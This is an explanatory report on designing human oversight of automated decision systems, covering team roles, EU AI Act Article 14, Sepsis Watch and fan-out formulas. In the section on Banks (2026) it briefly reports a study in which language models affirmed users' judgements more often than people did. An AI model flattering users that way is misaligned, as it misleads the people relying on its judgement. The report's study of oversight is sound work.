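# Designing human oversight of automated decision systems: team structure and shared interfaces

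## What human oversight of an automated decision system involves

In human oversight of an automated decision system, assigned people monitor the system and intervene to reduce the risk of harm. They do this in control rooms, hospitals, vehicle fleets and public offices, wherever software recommends or makes decisions that can injure people or deprive them of their rights. In air traffic control, for example, a controller is responsible for the aircraft in one sector of airspace. When software predicts that two of them will pass too close to each other, it computes a new route for one that it predicts will be free of conflict. The controller must accept, change or reject the route soon, because an aircraft in flight cannot stop and wait.

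The route may be wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses air traffic control as one of its worked cases and lists several ways such a tool can fail: its prediction is wrong, the new route solves one conflict but creates another, or the controller has information that never reached the software. So the controller checks the route against the radar, the flight strips (paper or electronic slips with each aircraft's details) and reports from ground staff.

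The controller does the overseen task, which is to keep aircraft apart and traffic moving, while also overseeing the software that helps with it. Every choice to accept or override a computed route is an act of oversight. A supervisor follows the load across many sectors and can merge or split them, engineers trace why a prediction failed, and compliance officers check that the organisation keeps to the rules. The controller and all these people are overseers, meaning people whose assigned job includes watching the automated system and stepping in. The controller is also an operator, an overseer who works directly with individual outputs as they arrive.

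### The working definition

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight of AI as a deliberate human activity that aims to mitigate, to a sufficient degree, the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. The definition came from a week-long meeting of researchers in computer science, psychology, philosophy and law, held in the summer of 2025 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science.

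Oversight is "deliberate" in that an organisation has to name the overseers, train them and give them a place in its structure. A controller who happens to glance at a neighbour's screen and catches a bad route has done something useful, but the organisation cannot rely on this happening. Oversight is also "distributed", meaning that it may spread over several people, ranks and organisations. Some may check single outputs while others look for patterns or check that rules are followed, and each needs an explicit share of the work.

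In this definition, monitoring means comparing the system's behaviour with a benchmark such as a performance threshold, a legal standard or a professional norm. Intervening includes stopping the system, correcting a single output, flagging a case, referring it to someone with more authority, and retraining the system. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harms from the system less likely and less severe, so an overseer who reads every output and signs every form without changing any outcome is not providing effective oversight.

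Some definitions of oversight are narrower. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) exclude engineering decisions and the monitoring of system performance, even when the person overseeing the system also does them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's own data protection authority, concentrates on oversight while the system is running because, according to its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), this is the critical period when a person can still act before an output takes effect. The wider definition is more useful for designing teams, since the operator who encounters a recurring fault on shift is seldom the person who can fix it.

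### The oversight loop

Gaube and colleagues model human oversight as a control loop, a process in which people keep adjusting their actions based on the effects they observe. Its four steps are monitoring, assessing risk, deciding, and intervening.

The controller monitors the conflict alert, the proposed route and the surrounding traffic. They then assess the risk by judging how bad things could get, drawing on the tool's recent record of false alerts, their confidence in their own judgement and how busy they are. Next, they decide whether to accept the route, adjust it, replace it with another, ask a pilot or the supervisor for confirmation, switch off the function and work by hand, call technical support, or leave things as they are. The intervention changes the traffic, the radar shows whether the gap between the two aircraft is opening, and the loop starts again. If an operator finds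 a fault that nobody can repair on shift, they report it to the engineers, who follow a slower loop of their own.

The model is useful because it separates failures that look alike from outside. It treats monitoring as signal detection, which means telling real signs of trouble from noise. Monitoring succeeds only if the relevant cue reaches the overseer, who must then notice it and interpret it correctly. Intervention requires an overseer with the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an available action that would help in the time left. If a wrong route gets through because the alert never appeared, the software needs fixing. If the alert appeared among forty others, the display needs fixing. If the controller saw the alert and misjudged it, the remedy may be training.

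### Three ways in which oversight succeeds

The same framework sets out three forms of success, each more demanding than the last. The simplest to describe is handover, in which a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Many air traffic organisations keep a basic backup system for this purpose, with just enough functions for every aircraft to land safely. Handover depends on situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. It also depends on someone or something noticing that the system has reached its limit. The EDPS warns against assuming that automated systems will pass unusual cases to people, because many have no mechanism for this. In a fatal crash in 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing the highway against a bright sky, so it could not alert the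 driver to the truck.

Error detection covers cases where the system runs normally but produces a bad output. The overseer has to recognise the output as bad and decide whether to override it. This is hard because no breakdown alerts the overseer to the problem.

The most ambitious form is what Gaube and colleagues call synergy, in which overseers correct wrong outputs and leave right ones alone well enough that people and system together perform better than either would separately. An unnecessary override counts as a failure because people also introduce errors. There is little evidence that synergy can be achieved reliably. Sterz and colleagues report critics' point that studies have not shown a dependable way to combine human and machine abilities so that the pair outperforms both members. They also describe a more encouraging line of work, in which a classifier proposes a set of answers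 that contains the right one with a guaranteed probability. The system decides if the set holds one answer, and a person chooses if it holds several. For some tasks, accuracy rose when the person could choose only from that set. This result is about classification, which differs from control-room work, but it suggests that how designers divide a choice matters as much as who makes it.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

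Harm reduction is a sound measure of oversight, but it can be assessed only after the system has been running for some time. Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions that a designer can examine beforehand. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if the overseer has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Their argument is conceptual, and the experiments they cite bear on it only indirectly, but real cases show fairly clearly what happens when one of the four conditions is missing.

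Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button removes this power, but organisations can remove it too. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, each with a different level of support. Advisers were formally allowed to change a job seeker's category, but according to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or forbade such changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

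An overseer with the power to intervene also needs epistemic access, which means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what the risk is and which action would avert it. The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic function, MCAS, that adjusted the stabiliser and sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly. Pilots had received little information about MCAS and inadequate training, and they hesitated or struggled to override it in emergencies. The EDPS lists this among the factors that contributed to two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019.

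Sterz and colleagues define self-control as the ability to decide on any of the available courses of action and carry it through, which includes the ability to keep paying attention. They give the example of a job monitoring autonomous vehicles that is so dull that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering. According to the EDPS's account of the investigations, the safety driver of an Uber test car was watching a television programme on a phone when the car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The US accident investigators also faulted Uber, because its system did too little to keep the driver's attention on the road. That part of the finding concerns the job more than the driver's character, although one could argue that the driver lacked fitting intentions rather than self-control.

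The last condition is that the overseer wants to mitigate the risk, with due regard for other interests. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax data with welfare recipients' reported incomes and sent out debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many passed them without proper review because internal targets rewarded volume. The EDPS treats this as a failure of intentions in people who had, at least in theory, the power and understanding to object. It also cites an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Participants were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Overseers' intentions therefore depend partly on their employer, and selecting overseers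 carefully will not fix a bad target.

Sterz and colleagues point out that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. Effectiveness is therefore moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. All four conditions come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues do not specify how much of each is enough in a given setting. Self-control is the least settled of the four. In a talk at the Dagstuhl seminar, two members of the same group named only three conditions, combining control and power, and the EDPS interprets self-control as agency, the freedom to override a decision when appropriate.

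### Why a lone monitor is weak

The simplest arrangement assigns one person to catch the system's mistakes. It has three well-known weaknesses.

One difficulty is that overseers lose vigilance. Often nothing goes wrong for long stretches, and Gaube and colleagues note, drawing on some 75 years of research, that people are poor at sustaining attention while passively watching. A more reliable system makes this worse because the overseer has fewer events to respond to and gets less practice.

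Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to miss what the system fails to flag, despite other available evidence. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI tool. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell significantly among both experienced readers and beginners. Sterz and colleagues point out that shifting attention away from a system that is nearly always right is rational. If nothing bad follows for a while, the habit becomes what psychologists call learned carelessness. Warning people about the bias is therefore unlikely to remove it as long as their experience with the system keeps reinforcing it.

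Heavy workload also weakens oversight. A busy overseer has less time to look for contrary evidence, and an alert that allows only a few seconds for an answer may leave no time to understand it. An air traffic controller can be bored and overloaded at different times in the same shift. Gaube and colleagues list heavy workload as one of two reasons real-time oversight may fail in air traffic control, along with unclear responsibilities between controller and supervisor.

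The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that organisations install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. She concluded that nobody can verify such a system step by step in real time, and that a monitor can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. The presence of a human monitor is therefore weak evidence of safety. Oversight can still be useful, and Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which operators did identify the errors of automated systems, though they call the overall record mixed. Adding a second person is the obvious remedy, but someone who sees the same screen and recommendation is open to the same bias.

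### Approval and supervision

Oversight also differs in what happens when the overseer does nothing. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the Dagstuhl seminar report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, includes a talk by the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg that separates human approval of each output ("human in the loop") from monitoring with the possibility to intervene ("human on the loop"). An action that needs approval is blocked until the overseer gives it, while a monitored action proceeds unless the overseer intervenes.

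One medical device can involve both supervision and approval. The automated insulin pumps that Gaube and colleagues analyse adjust the background dose by themselves, often while the patient sleeps. The patient supervises this process and can suspend the pump at any time. Meal doses need the patient's approval, since the pump only recommends a dose, which the patient accepts or changes. The controller in the opening case also has an approval role, because the computed route takes effect only if the controller passes it on to the pilot.

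Approval is probably safer than supervision when there is time to think, but it can become a formality without anyone deciding that it should. In 2017, police in Durham, England, introduced a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the rating. The EDPS holds that a decision is still, in effect, automated if a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. It recommends that deployers who see such reliance treat the system as if it acted alone. Under supervision, an overseer may be attentive and right but still act too late. Fast work makes both failures more likely, and a designer who switches from one arrangement to the other trades one risk for another.

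### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, makes human oversight a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers, who develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider builds them into the system or specifies them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

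The article then lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor its operation;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

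For remote biometric identification, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 also requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

Most of the four conditions have a counterpart in the law. Sterz and colleagues, who examined the text shortly before its final adoption, match the powers to override and to stop with causal power and self-control, and the duties on understanding and interpretation with epistemic access. Fitting intentions have hardly any equivalent, because the law regulates conduct. Sterz and colleagues also criticise the list as uneven, because a stop button is very concrete while "properly understand" is very vague, and because the list names only automation bias although exhaustion and other biases matter too. The stop clause needs particular care in high-tempo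 work. Halting the software in a control room does not halt the aircraft, so a safe state there has to include some means for the controllers to carry on.

None of this applies yet. The Act was originally due to apply in full by August 2027, but technical standards and national authorities were late, so the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk requirements, including Article 14. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. High-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public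 authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

Aviation has its own rules on AI safety components, which the European Union requires to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. In response, EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The legal requirements for the controller's route-finding tool will therefore depend largely on how the aviation rules adapt Article 14.

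## Dividing oversight among operators, supervisors and engineers

An air traffic controller who rejects a bad route keeps two aircraft apart, but the software will compute the same route again under the same conditions. Correcting an output and correcting the system that produced it require different information, happen at different speeds, and are usually done by different people. Gaube and colleagues therefore divide oversight into at least three layers, which they call real-time, systemic and compliance oversight.

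### The three layers

Real-time oversight means monitoring individual outputs as they occur and halting, changing or overriding them before they do harm. A radiologist does this when correcting an AI-generated report on one patient. The radiologist sees the case in detail and has to act before anyone relies on the report, but cannot change the model that produced it.

Systemic oversight means watching patterns over many outputs in order to change the system. A designer might notice over several weeks that a model's accuracy is drifting, and retrain it. Systemic overseers can also change the task, the training of the staff or the way the organisation divides the work. Some faults are visible only at this level, such as a hiring tool rating one group of applicants lower than another, which an overseer can't tell from a single score.

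Compliance oversight means checking that the system and its users follow laws, contracts and internal rules, and enforcing them. A hospital's compliance officer might study patient reports and order the developers to retrain a model. Gaube and colleagues define this layer as monitoring in real time, but compliance staff in their examples rely heavily on reports, logs and audits, so they will often learn of a problem after it has happened.

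The layers describe roles, and one person can hold several. For example, a radiologist who corrects a report and tells the engineers about a series of similar errors contributes to two layers.

### Who can do what in air traffic control

Gaube and colleagues describe oversight in air traffic control in an appendix. Members of the group who knew the field used a template for documenting oversight to describe how the work is arranged. They did not measure how often this arrangement catches errors.

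| Role | What they see | When they act | What they can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sector controller | Alerts, predicted flight paths and recommended routes for one sector, alongside radar and flight strips | Continuously, while aircraft are in the air | A single recommendation; the use of a tool in their sector |
| Shift supervisor | Traffic load, tool performance and controllers' workload across sectors | During the shift | The division of sectors; whether a tool stays on |
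| Engineers and developers | Logged predictions, accepted and rejected recommendations, incident reports | After an incident, or in weekly or monthly reviews | The software, its data and its interface |
| Compliance staff | Audit findings, incident reports, aggregated logs | In routine audits, and after incidents or system changes | Whether a system or a person may continue to work; what others must fix or prove |

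The controller's tools propose routes and predict traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead. Each controller must also pass aircraft safely to the next sector, and planning controllers coordinate these transfers. Aircraft cross sector boundaries often, so a bad route in one sector can cause problems in a neighbouring one within minutes.

Supervisors oversee the controllers as well as the software. A dashboard shows them the load in each sector. They merge adjoining sectors when traffic is light and split them when it is heavy, so that controllers remain able to check what the tools recommend. Supervisors also belong to the systemic layer, because they test the tools and ask controllers in different sectors whether they are seeing the same errors.

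The case is less clear about who switches off a faulty tool. One passage gives both controllers and supervisors the authority to disable a malfunctioning system. Another says that controllers make immediate decisions for their own sectors and supervisors decide whether a system is on or off. These are compatible if a controller may stop using a tool locally and only a supervisor may withdraw it from the whole room. A control centre would have to write down this division of authority, so that a faulty tool does not stay on while controllers and supervisors each leave the decision to the other.

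### Following one wrong prediction

Suppose the software is using an outdated wind estimate. It predicts that one aircraft will reach a point near the sector boundary two minutes later than it really will. It then recommends a route for a second aircraft that seems clear but would bring the two aircraft too close together.

If the controller sees on the radar that the first aircraft is ahead of its predicted position, the controller rejects the route and sends the second aircraft another way. If the controller is too busy to compare the radar position with the prediction, the second aircraft takes the route, and the next person able to notice the error is probably the controller of the neighbouring sector.

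Even when the controller catches the error, the engineers may not learn of it. The control system logs every action, including the rejection, but controllers also reject sound routes because they have information that the software lacks or simply prefer another solution. An engineer reading the log later cannot tell whether a rejected route was faulty unless the controller has added a reason.

A controller two sectors away may reject a similar route on the same afternoon. Each controller has seen only one oddity. The supervisor is best placed to connect the two, but only if both controllers mention them and the supervisor is not too busy splitting sectors. A controller may assume that the supervisor has noticed the pattern, while the supervisor assumes that the controllers would have reported it.

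If a report does go further, system and safety engineers have to turn an operational complaint ("the tool is wrong near the boundary") into a technical one ("the wind data arrive late"). They can't do this from the final prediction alone. Gaube and colleagues recommend logging the intermediate steps, such as the wind estimate, the assumed performance of the aircraft and the calculation for each point on the route. An engineer can use these logs to replay the case and find the wrong input.

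Repairs also take time, because a changed system often has to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before it goes into use. The faulty version may stay in the control room until then, so the engineers have to pass their finding on to the controllers as a warning or a temporary procedure.

Compliance staff can demand the logs, order a correction or suspend the system, but they may not see a fault if logging is late or nobody can trace data from one system to another. The choice of measure can also hide a fault. In the air traffic case, the primary measure is safety incidents, although the organisation also logs software errors that lead to no incident. A fault causes no incidents as long as controllers catch it, so it may rank low on the list of repairs until a controller misses it.

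### Guiding people from a distance

Supervisors, engineers and compliance staff work at a distance from events and influence them mainly through instructions written earlier. The people who carry out those instructions will meet situations that nobody foresaw. Woods and Shattuck (2000) named this problem in *Distant Supervision–Local Action Given the Potential for Surprise*, and Shattuck and Woods (2000) describe its structure in a companion chapter, *Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems*. A remote supervisor, who has the wider view, works through several local actors, who control the process directly and know the detail. The chapter's examples include military command, air traffic control and nuclear power plants.

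Written procedures alone do not bridge this distance. Shattuck and Woods cite a 1987 field study of technicians working with an expert system, a program that encodes specialists' knowledge as rules. In 78% of cases, the correct way to solve the problem differed from the planned one. Shattuck and Woods also cite research on nuclear power plants, which found that some operators erred by continuing to follow a rule after circumstances had changed, and others by adapting without the knowledge they needed to reach the goal.

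A supervisor who tightens procedures to prevent the second error makes the first more likely. Shattuck and Woods explain this drawback of tight control with an idea from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. If the environment can produce ten different disturbances and the local actor has only one permitted response, the outcomes will vary as much as the disturbances do. A second permitted response can cut that variety by up to half. But the more discretion local actors have, the harder it is to coordinate them. For example, two air traffic controllers may each choose a sensible route around the same storm and send their aircraft into the same gap.

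A supervisor cannot simply wait for a surprise and then take charge, because that requires information from the local actors just when they are busiest. A supervisor who becomes absorbed in one local problem also loses sight of the others.

Shattuck and Woods examine the alternative, in which supervisors communicate their intent, meaning the goal of a plan and the reasons for it, so that local actors can adapt the plan as the supervisors would. The US Army was a good place to study this because its commanders write their intent explicitly into their orders. In most other organisations, people have to infer it from the procedures.

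The study involved four active-duty battalions. Each battalion commander and his staff received an order from the level above and wrote their own, including a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then developed their orders from the battalion order and briefed them back to the battalion commander. An investigator read all the orders and devised two surprises for each battalion. In one, something blocked the company's mission, but the battalion commander's larger objective was still within reach. In the other, the company succeeded unexpectedly well and had to decide what to do next. The statement of intent contained enough information to guide a response to both surprises.

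The battalion commander first described what he would expect his subordinates to do. Each company commander then worked through the same two surprises, thinking aloud on video. The battalion commander watched the recordings and judged whether the responses matched his intent. Sixteen company commanders took part, for a total of 32 episodes.

The battalion commanders judged that the company commander's response matched the expected one in 17 of 32 cases (53%). Shattuck and Woods discounted six of these. In three, the company commander had misread the situation and arrived at the expected action by coincidence. In the other three, the response differed substantially from the expected one, but the battalion commander had accepted it because his subordinate was "thinking along the right lines". That left 11 matches (34%).

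Company commanders who matched the intent first established where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the order and its statement of intent, and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting. Those who failed generally did not mention the intent. Some stuck to their assigned mission while an event nearby endangered the whole operation, some waited for more information, and one chose a manoeuvre he did not have time to complete.

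The 32 episodes come from only four battalions, so the percentages are rough. The study had no comparison group working without statements of intent, so it cannot show how much the statements helped. The officers who consulted the intent may have been the more capable ones, and a decision that matched the commander's expectation was not necessarily a good one. Still, these were professionals in an organisation that trains people to write intent statements, and they had briefed their plans back to the commander beforehand. An engineering team that sends controllers a page of instructions about a new tool has little reason to expect a better result.

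Shattuck and Woods attribute part of the failure to how the statements were written. Army doctrine called for them to describe what the unit had to achieve, but many prescribed a detailed method, which is useless once the method is blocked. Shattuck and Woods recommend describing the goal and the limits of acceptable action, and using hypothetical situations to test whether subordinates have understood. In the wind example, an instruction to reject the tool's routes within a certain distance of the boundary covers only the cases the engineer foresaw. A controller who also knows that the wind data are late, and that the aim is to keep arrival times at the boundary reliable, can recognise the same fault elsewhere in the sector.

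### Sepsis Watch and the work that the plan left out

A plan can also leave out parts of the overseer's own job. Sepsis Watch, a warning tool at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, is a well-documented case. It estimates which emergency patients are likely to develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that can lead to organ failure. In *The Human Body is a Black Box*, Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019) describe how they built and introduced it.

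An earlier warning system at Duke sent alerts directly to clinicians. For some high-risk patients, a message popped up more than 100 times a day, and staff cancelled 86% of the notifications. The Sepsis Watch team therefore placed a nurse from the hospital's rapid response team between the model and the physician. The nurse watched the emergency patients remotely on a tablet. The model updated its risk scores every hour. When it rated a patient as high-risk, or a patient met the criteria for sepsis, the nurse telephoned the responsible physician. Only the physician could diagnose sepsis or order treatment. If the physician did so, the nurse followed the patient until the recommended steps were complete.

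At the threshold for a high-risk warning, about one patient in five went on to meet the sepsis criteria, so most of these warnings were false alarms. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, a 2025 review, reports that during the pilot an average of 14 patients a day met the criteria and 7 were at high risk.

The team planned the nurses' role and settled the workflow with them in the months before they began on 5 November 2018, according to Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Sepsis Watch*. But much of the work that made the role function was unplanned. The nurses started to open each patient's chart before calling so that they could present the whole case and answer questions, a step Sendak and colleagues had not specified. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) later described chart review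 as part of the procedure.

Sandhu and colleagues interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency physicians and found more such improvisation. Nurses grouped several patients into one call, avoided calling just before a shift change and asked whether it was a good moment to talk. In Data & Society's *Repairing Innovation*, Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins call this "repair work". A new tool had disrupted the established relations between nurses and physicians, and the nurses repaired them with tact and clinical knowledge. Elish and Watkins add that such work often goes unseen and undervalued. Designers who omit it from the job description will probably not plan staff time for it.

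Using nurses as intermediaries had drawbacks. Physicians preferred a person to a pop-up, but calls still interrupted them, and one physician complained of hearing about sepsis an hour after ordering the tests for it. If a physician was resuscitating someone, a nurse might wait an hour or two to get through. Nurses sometimes delayed a call until more results appeared in the chart, which used up some of the time the early warning was supposed to gain. When physicians asked why the model had rated a patient as high-risk, nurses could not answer because the model's output includes no reasons.

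The nurses were good at filtering out false alarms and prompting physicians to look again, but they were a weak check on a physician who wrongly dismissed a warning. One nurse told Sandhu and colleagues that she did not disagree when a physician was not worried about sepsis, because she was looking at a screen and the physician knew the patient.

At Duke, nurses' concerns reached people who could change the system. The developers remained responsible for the model after launch and displayed its live output on a large monitor in their office. A committee of clinical and technical leaders met monthly to review cases and complaints. The hospital later stopped requiring a call when the physician had already ruled out sepsis or begun treatment. Sandhu and colleagues attribute this change to the interviews.

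Both studies come largely from the team that developed the tool, although an independently funded anthropologist carried out the interviews and observations for the first. In the second, four of the 15 participants had helped with the design. Interviews cannot establish whether patients did better. The nurses generally believed that the program had improved sepsis detection and completion of the recommended treatment steps, while the physicians were less positive. The evidence is stronger on how the work was done, because the nurses and the physicians they spoke to by telephone described many of the same difficulties.

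### Oversight that teams already do

Hospitals divided up the checking of decisions long before they had AI tools. The position paper *High-stakes team based public sector decision making and AI oversight* argues that theories of the "human in the loop" have overlooked this division of work. These theories assume that one decision-maker steps in at the critical moment, but hierarchical teams make many of the most serious public decisions.

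*'Team-in-the-loop'* (Morgan, Hashem and colleagues, 2023) develops the argument through the example of hospitals in England and Wales. It uses the political economist Elinor Ostrom's framework for describing an institution's written and unwritten rules. Each admitted patient has a named consultant, a senior doctor who carries overall responsibility. Consultants question junior doctors about their reasoning, which both tests the recommendation and trains the junior. Specialists from several disciplines meet to settle a treatment plan. Professional bodies license and discipline doctors, and the courts judge their conduct by professional standards. These are all forms of oversight that a model with a single overseer and a single machine leaves out.

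Introducing an AI tool can unintentionally weaken these checks. A consultant can ask a junior doctor what else might explain the symptoms, but a junior who is passing on a score has no good answer, as the Sepsis Watch nurses discovered. If software takes over routine tasks, juniors may also lose the practice that would have taught them to oversee others. Morgan and colleagues suggest bringing data specialists into clinical meetings to question the tools, but they report that the health service often pays these specialists on administrative grades and has few of them in senior posts. A systemic overseer with so little standing may struggle to get a clinical tool withdrawn.

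Hierarchy also obstructs oversight. Morgan and colleagues cite research on the "authority gradient", the difference in rank that makes junior staff reluctant to offer opinions, and sometimes even facts, to their seniors. As a result, an important observation can go unreported even on a team with many trained observers. Their paper is a high-level analysis based mainly on existing literature, and they call for empirical work. It makes a good case for mapping a team's existing checks before adding a tool, but it does not establish that those checks will catch the errors of AI systems.

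Banks (2026) goes further in *Humans-around-the-loop*, arguing that the quality of oversight depends on the relationships professionals who use a system have with one another, with its developers, and with the people their decisions affect. On this view, a person's ability to oversee a system changes from one workplace to another. Banks worries that confident AI outputs will discourage professionals from consulting one another. She cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did, but that result concerns conversational models and is weak evidence about tools such as conflict alerts on a radar screen. Sepsis Watch offers more direct support for her argument. Nurses found it hard to speak freely to physicians they had never worked with, and the calls went better as the two groups got used to each other.

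### More roles, more gaps

Every additional role adds a point where information or responsibility can be lost. Gaube and colleagues' own hiring case illustrates this objection. An AI system transcribes applicants' recorded interviews and scores their suitability from 0 to 100 percent. Poor audio causes transcription errors, which are worse for applicants whose first language is not English, so their scores may be too low.

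A hiring manager oversees individual scores and can ignore a score. A tool warns the manager of poor audio and transcription errors. A technician watches a dashboard of performance and fairness measures for whole groups. Compliance officers judge whether a reported problem amounts to unfair treatment. In theory, this division is sensible because each of them can see something the others cannot.

When Gaube and colleagues documented the roles and decision thresholds, they found a risk that responsibility would become diffuse between two formally designated overseers. They do not specify which two, but the technician and the compliance officer are plausible candidates. Both may stop the scoring module, and all the overseers are to decide according to their training, their duties and their own discretion. If scores for one group of applicants begin to fall, the technician can send a warning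 and leave the question of fairness to compliance. The compliance officer can wait for firmer evidence from the technician. The hiring manager, who has heard nothing definite, goes on using the scores. All three have done something defensible, and the module is still running. (People may also put less effort into a task that they share, which psychologists call social loafing, but the gap would exist even if everyone worked hard.)

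Experts identified this risk on paper, and nobody observed it causing harm. It is still a serious objection to adding overseers as a general remedy, but a weaker one to dividing oversight at all, because a hiring manager looking at one applicant cannot detect a bias that appears only across hundreds, and a technician looking at averages cannot help an applicant whose microphone failed. The hiring organisation could keep both roles and require the technician to stop the module once the scores of two groups diverge by a set amount. The compliance officer could still stop it earlier, but neither would have a reason to wait for the other.

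## How many automated systems a team can watch

Span is the number of automated systems that one overseer or team watches. Doubling the span halves the labour cost of overseeing each system, so companies have a reason to increase it. The span that staff can manage depends on how often the systems need a person, how long each case takes, and whether cases tend to arrive together.

### The fan-out formula

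In robotics, fan-out is the number of robots one person can operate effectively at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after its operator turns to something else. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to understand the robot's situation, decide what it should do and instruct it.

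Each robot goes through a cycle of neglect time plus interaction time, and it occupies the operator only during the interaction. The share of the operator's time that it takes up is therefore

interaction time / (neglect time + interaction time)

If each robot takes up a tenth of the operator's time, the operator can manage ten of them. In general, the span is one divided by that share, which simplifies to

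span = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a delivery robot can run for nine minutes before it needs help, and helping it takes one minute. The span is 9 / 1 + 1 = 10. The operator helps the first robot, spends a minute on each of the nine others, and gets back to the first just as its nine minutes run out. The "+ 1" stands for the robot that the operator is helping.

This schedule assumes that the robots are identical and need help at evenly spaced times, and that the operator never rests and switches between robots instantly. Olsen and Goodrich do not expect real operators to work this way. They argue that interaction time grows with the number of robots, because the operator has to find the one that needs help and then work out what was happening to it. They suspect that working out what was happening limits how many robots one operator can manage more than anything else does,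 however capable the robots are.

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, tested a version of the formula with simulated robots searching a maze. Eight people raced for cash prizes to find ten targets. Each had 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and the study measured how many were moving on average. People kept 1.46 of the simplest robots moving, which stopped at any obstacle. They kept 2.94 moving when the robots could bounce off obstacles, and 5.11 when the robots could plan a path around nearby obstacles. In mazes with fewer obstacles, they kept 9.09 of the planning robots moving.

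All three types had the same controls, so if the formula is right, interaction time should have been the same for each. Olsen and Wood could not measure it directly, because people spend most of it thinking, so they calculated it from the other two quantities. The results for the three types were 3.06, 2.77 and 2.88, with no statistically significant difference. The formula did less well when a smaller display forced people to scroll. The calculated interaction time rose by 25% to 46% and was no longer the same for all types.

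The more useful finding for a designer is that the average span rose from about five robots to about nine when the maze became easier, with the same planning robots and the same screen. So a span measured in a quiet district is a poor guide to the span in a busy one. These robots also never crashed or fell into holes, and keeping robots moving is a much lower standard than keeping them safe.

Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time by leaving robots alone until they got stuck. The figures were too high because real users stepped in sooner, when they saw a dead end ahead or did not trust the robot to get out of trouble. An engineer who calculates span from the machine's performance alone will probably make the same mistake.

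### Time that systems spend waiting

A robot that needs help does not always get it at once. The operator may be busy with another robot, or may not have noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add this waiting time to the formula:

span = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each delivery robot waits one minute for attention, the span falls from 10 to 9 / (1 + 1) + 1 = 5.5. The revised formula is deliberately cautious, because a waiting robot takes up none of the operator's time. The operator could accept more than five robots, but more of them would be idle or going wrong at any given moment. Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that rule alone, the operator in the example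 should have seven robots, which leaves three minutes in every ten free.

Cummings and Mitchell measured these waits by having 12 people, most of them student officers or active-duty personnel, each supervise four simulated military drones. The drones flew planned routes to targets with deadlines, and the operators had to change the plans when something unexpected happened, seven times in one half-hour session and 13 times in the other. Operators took an average of 81.5 seconds to solve a problem once they had turned to the drone. The average wait was 35 seconds when a drone had to queue behind another, and 263.7 seconds when the operator had not noticed the problem.

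With the waits included, the predicted span fell by 36% to 67%, depending on which of four decision aids the operator had. The most automated aid armed and fired the drones' weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Even with this aid, unnoticed problems cut the predicted span by 36%. Another aid warned of busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule. Its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones and could not effectively control the four they had.

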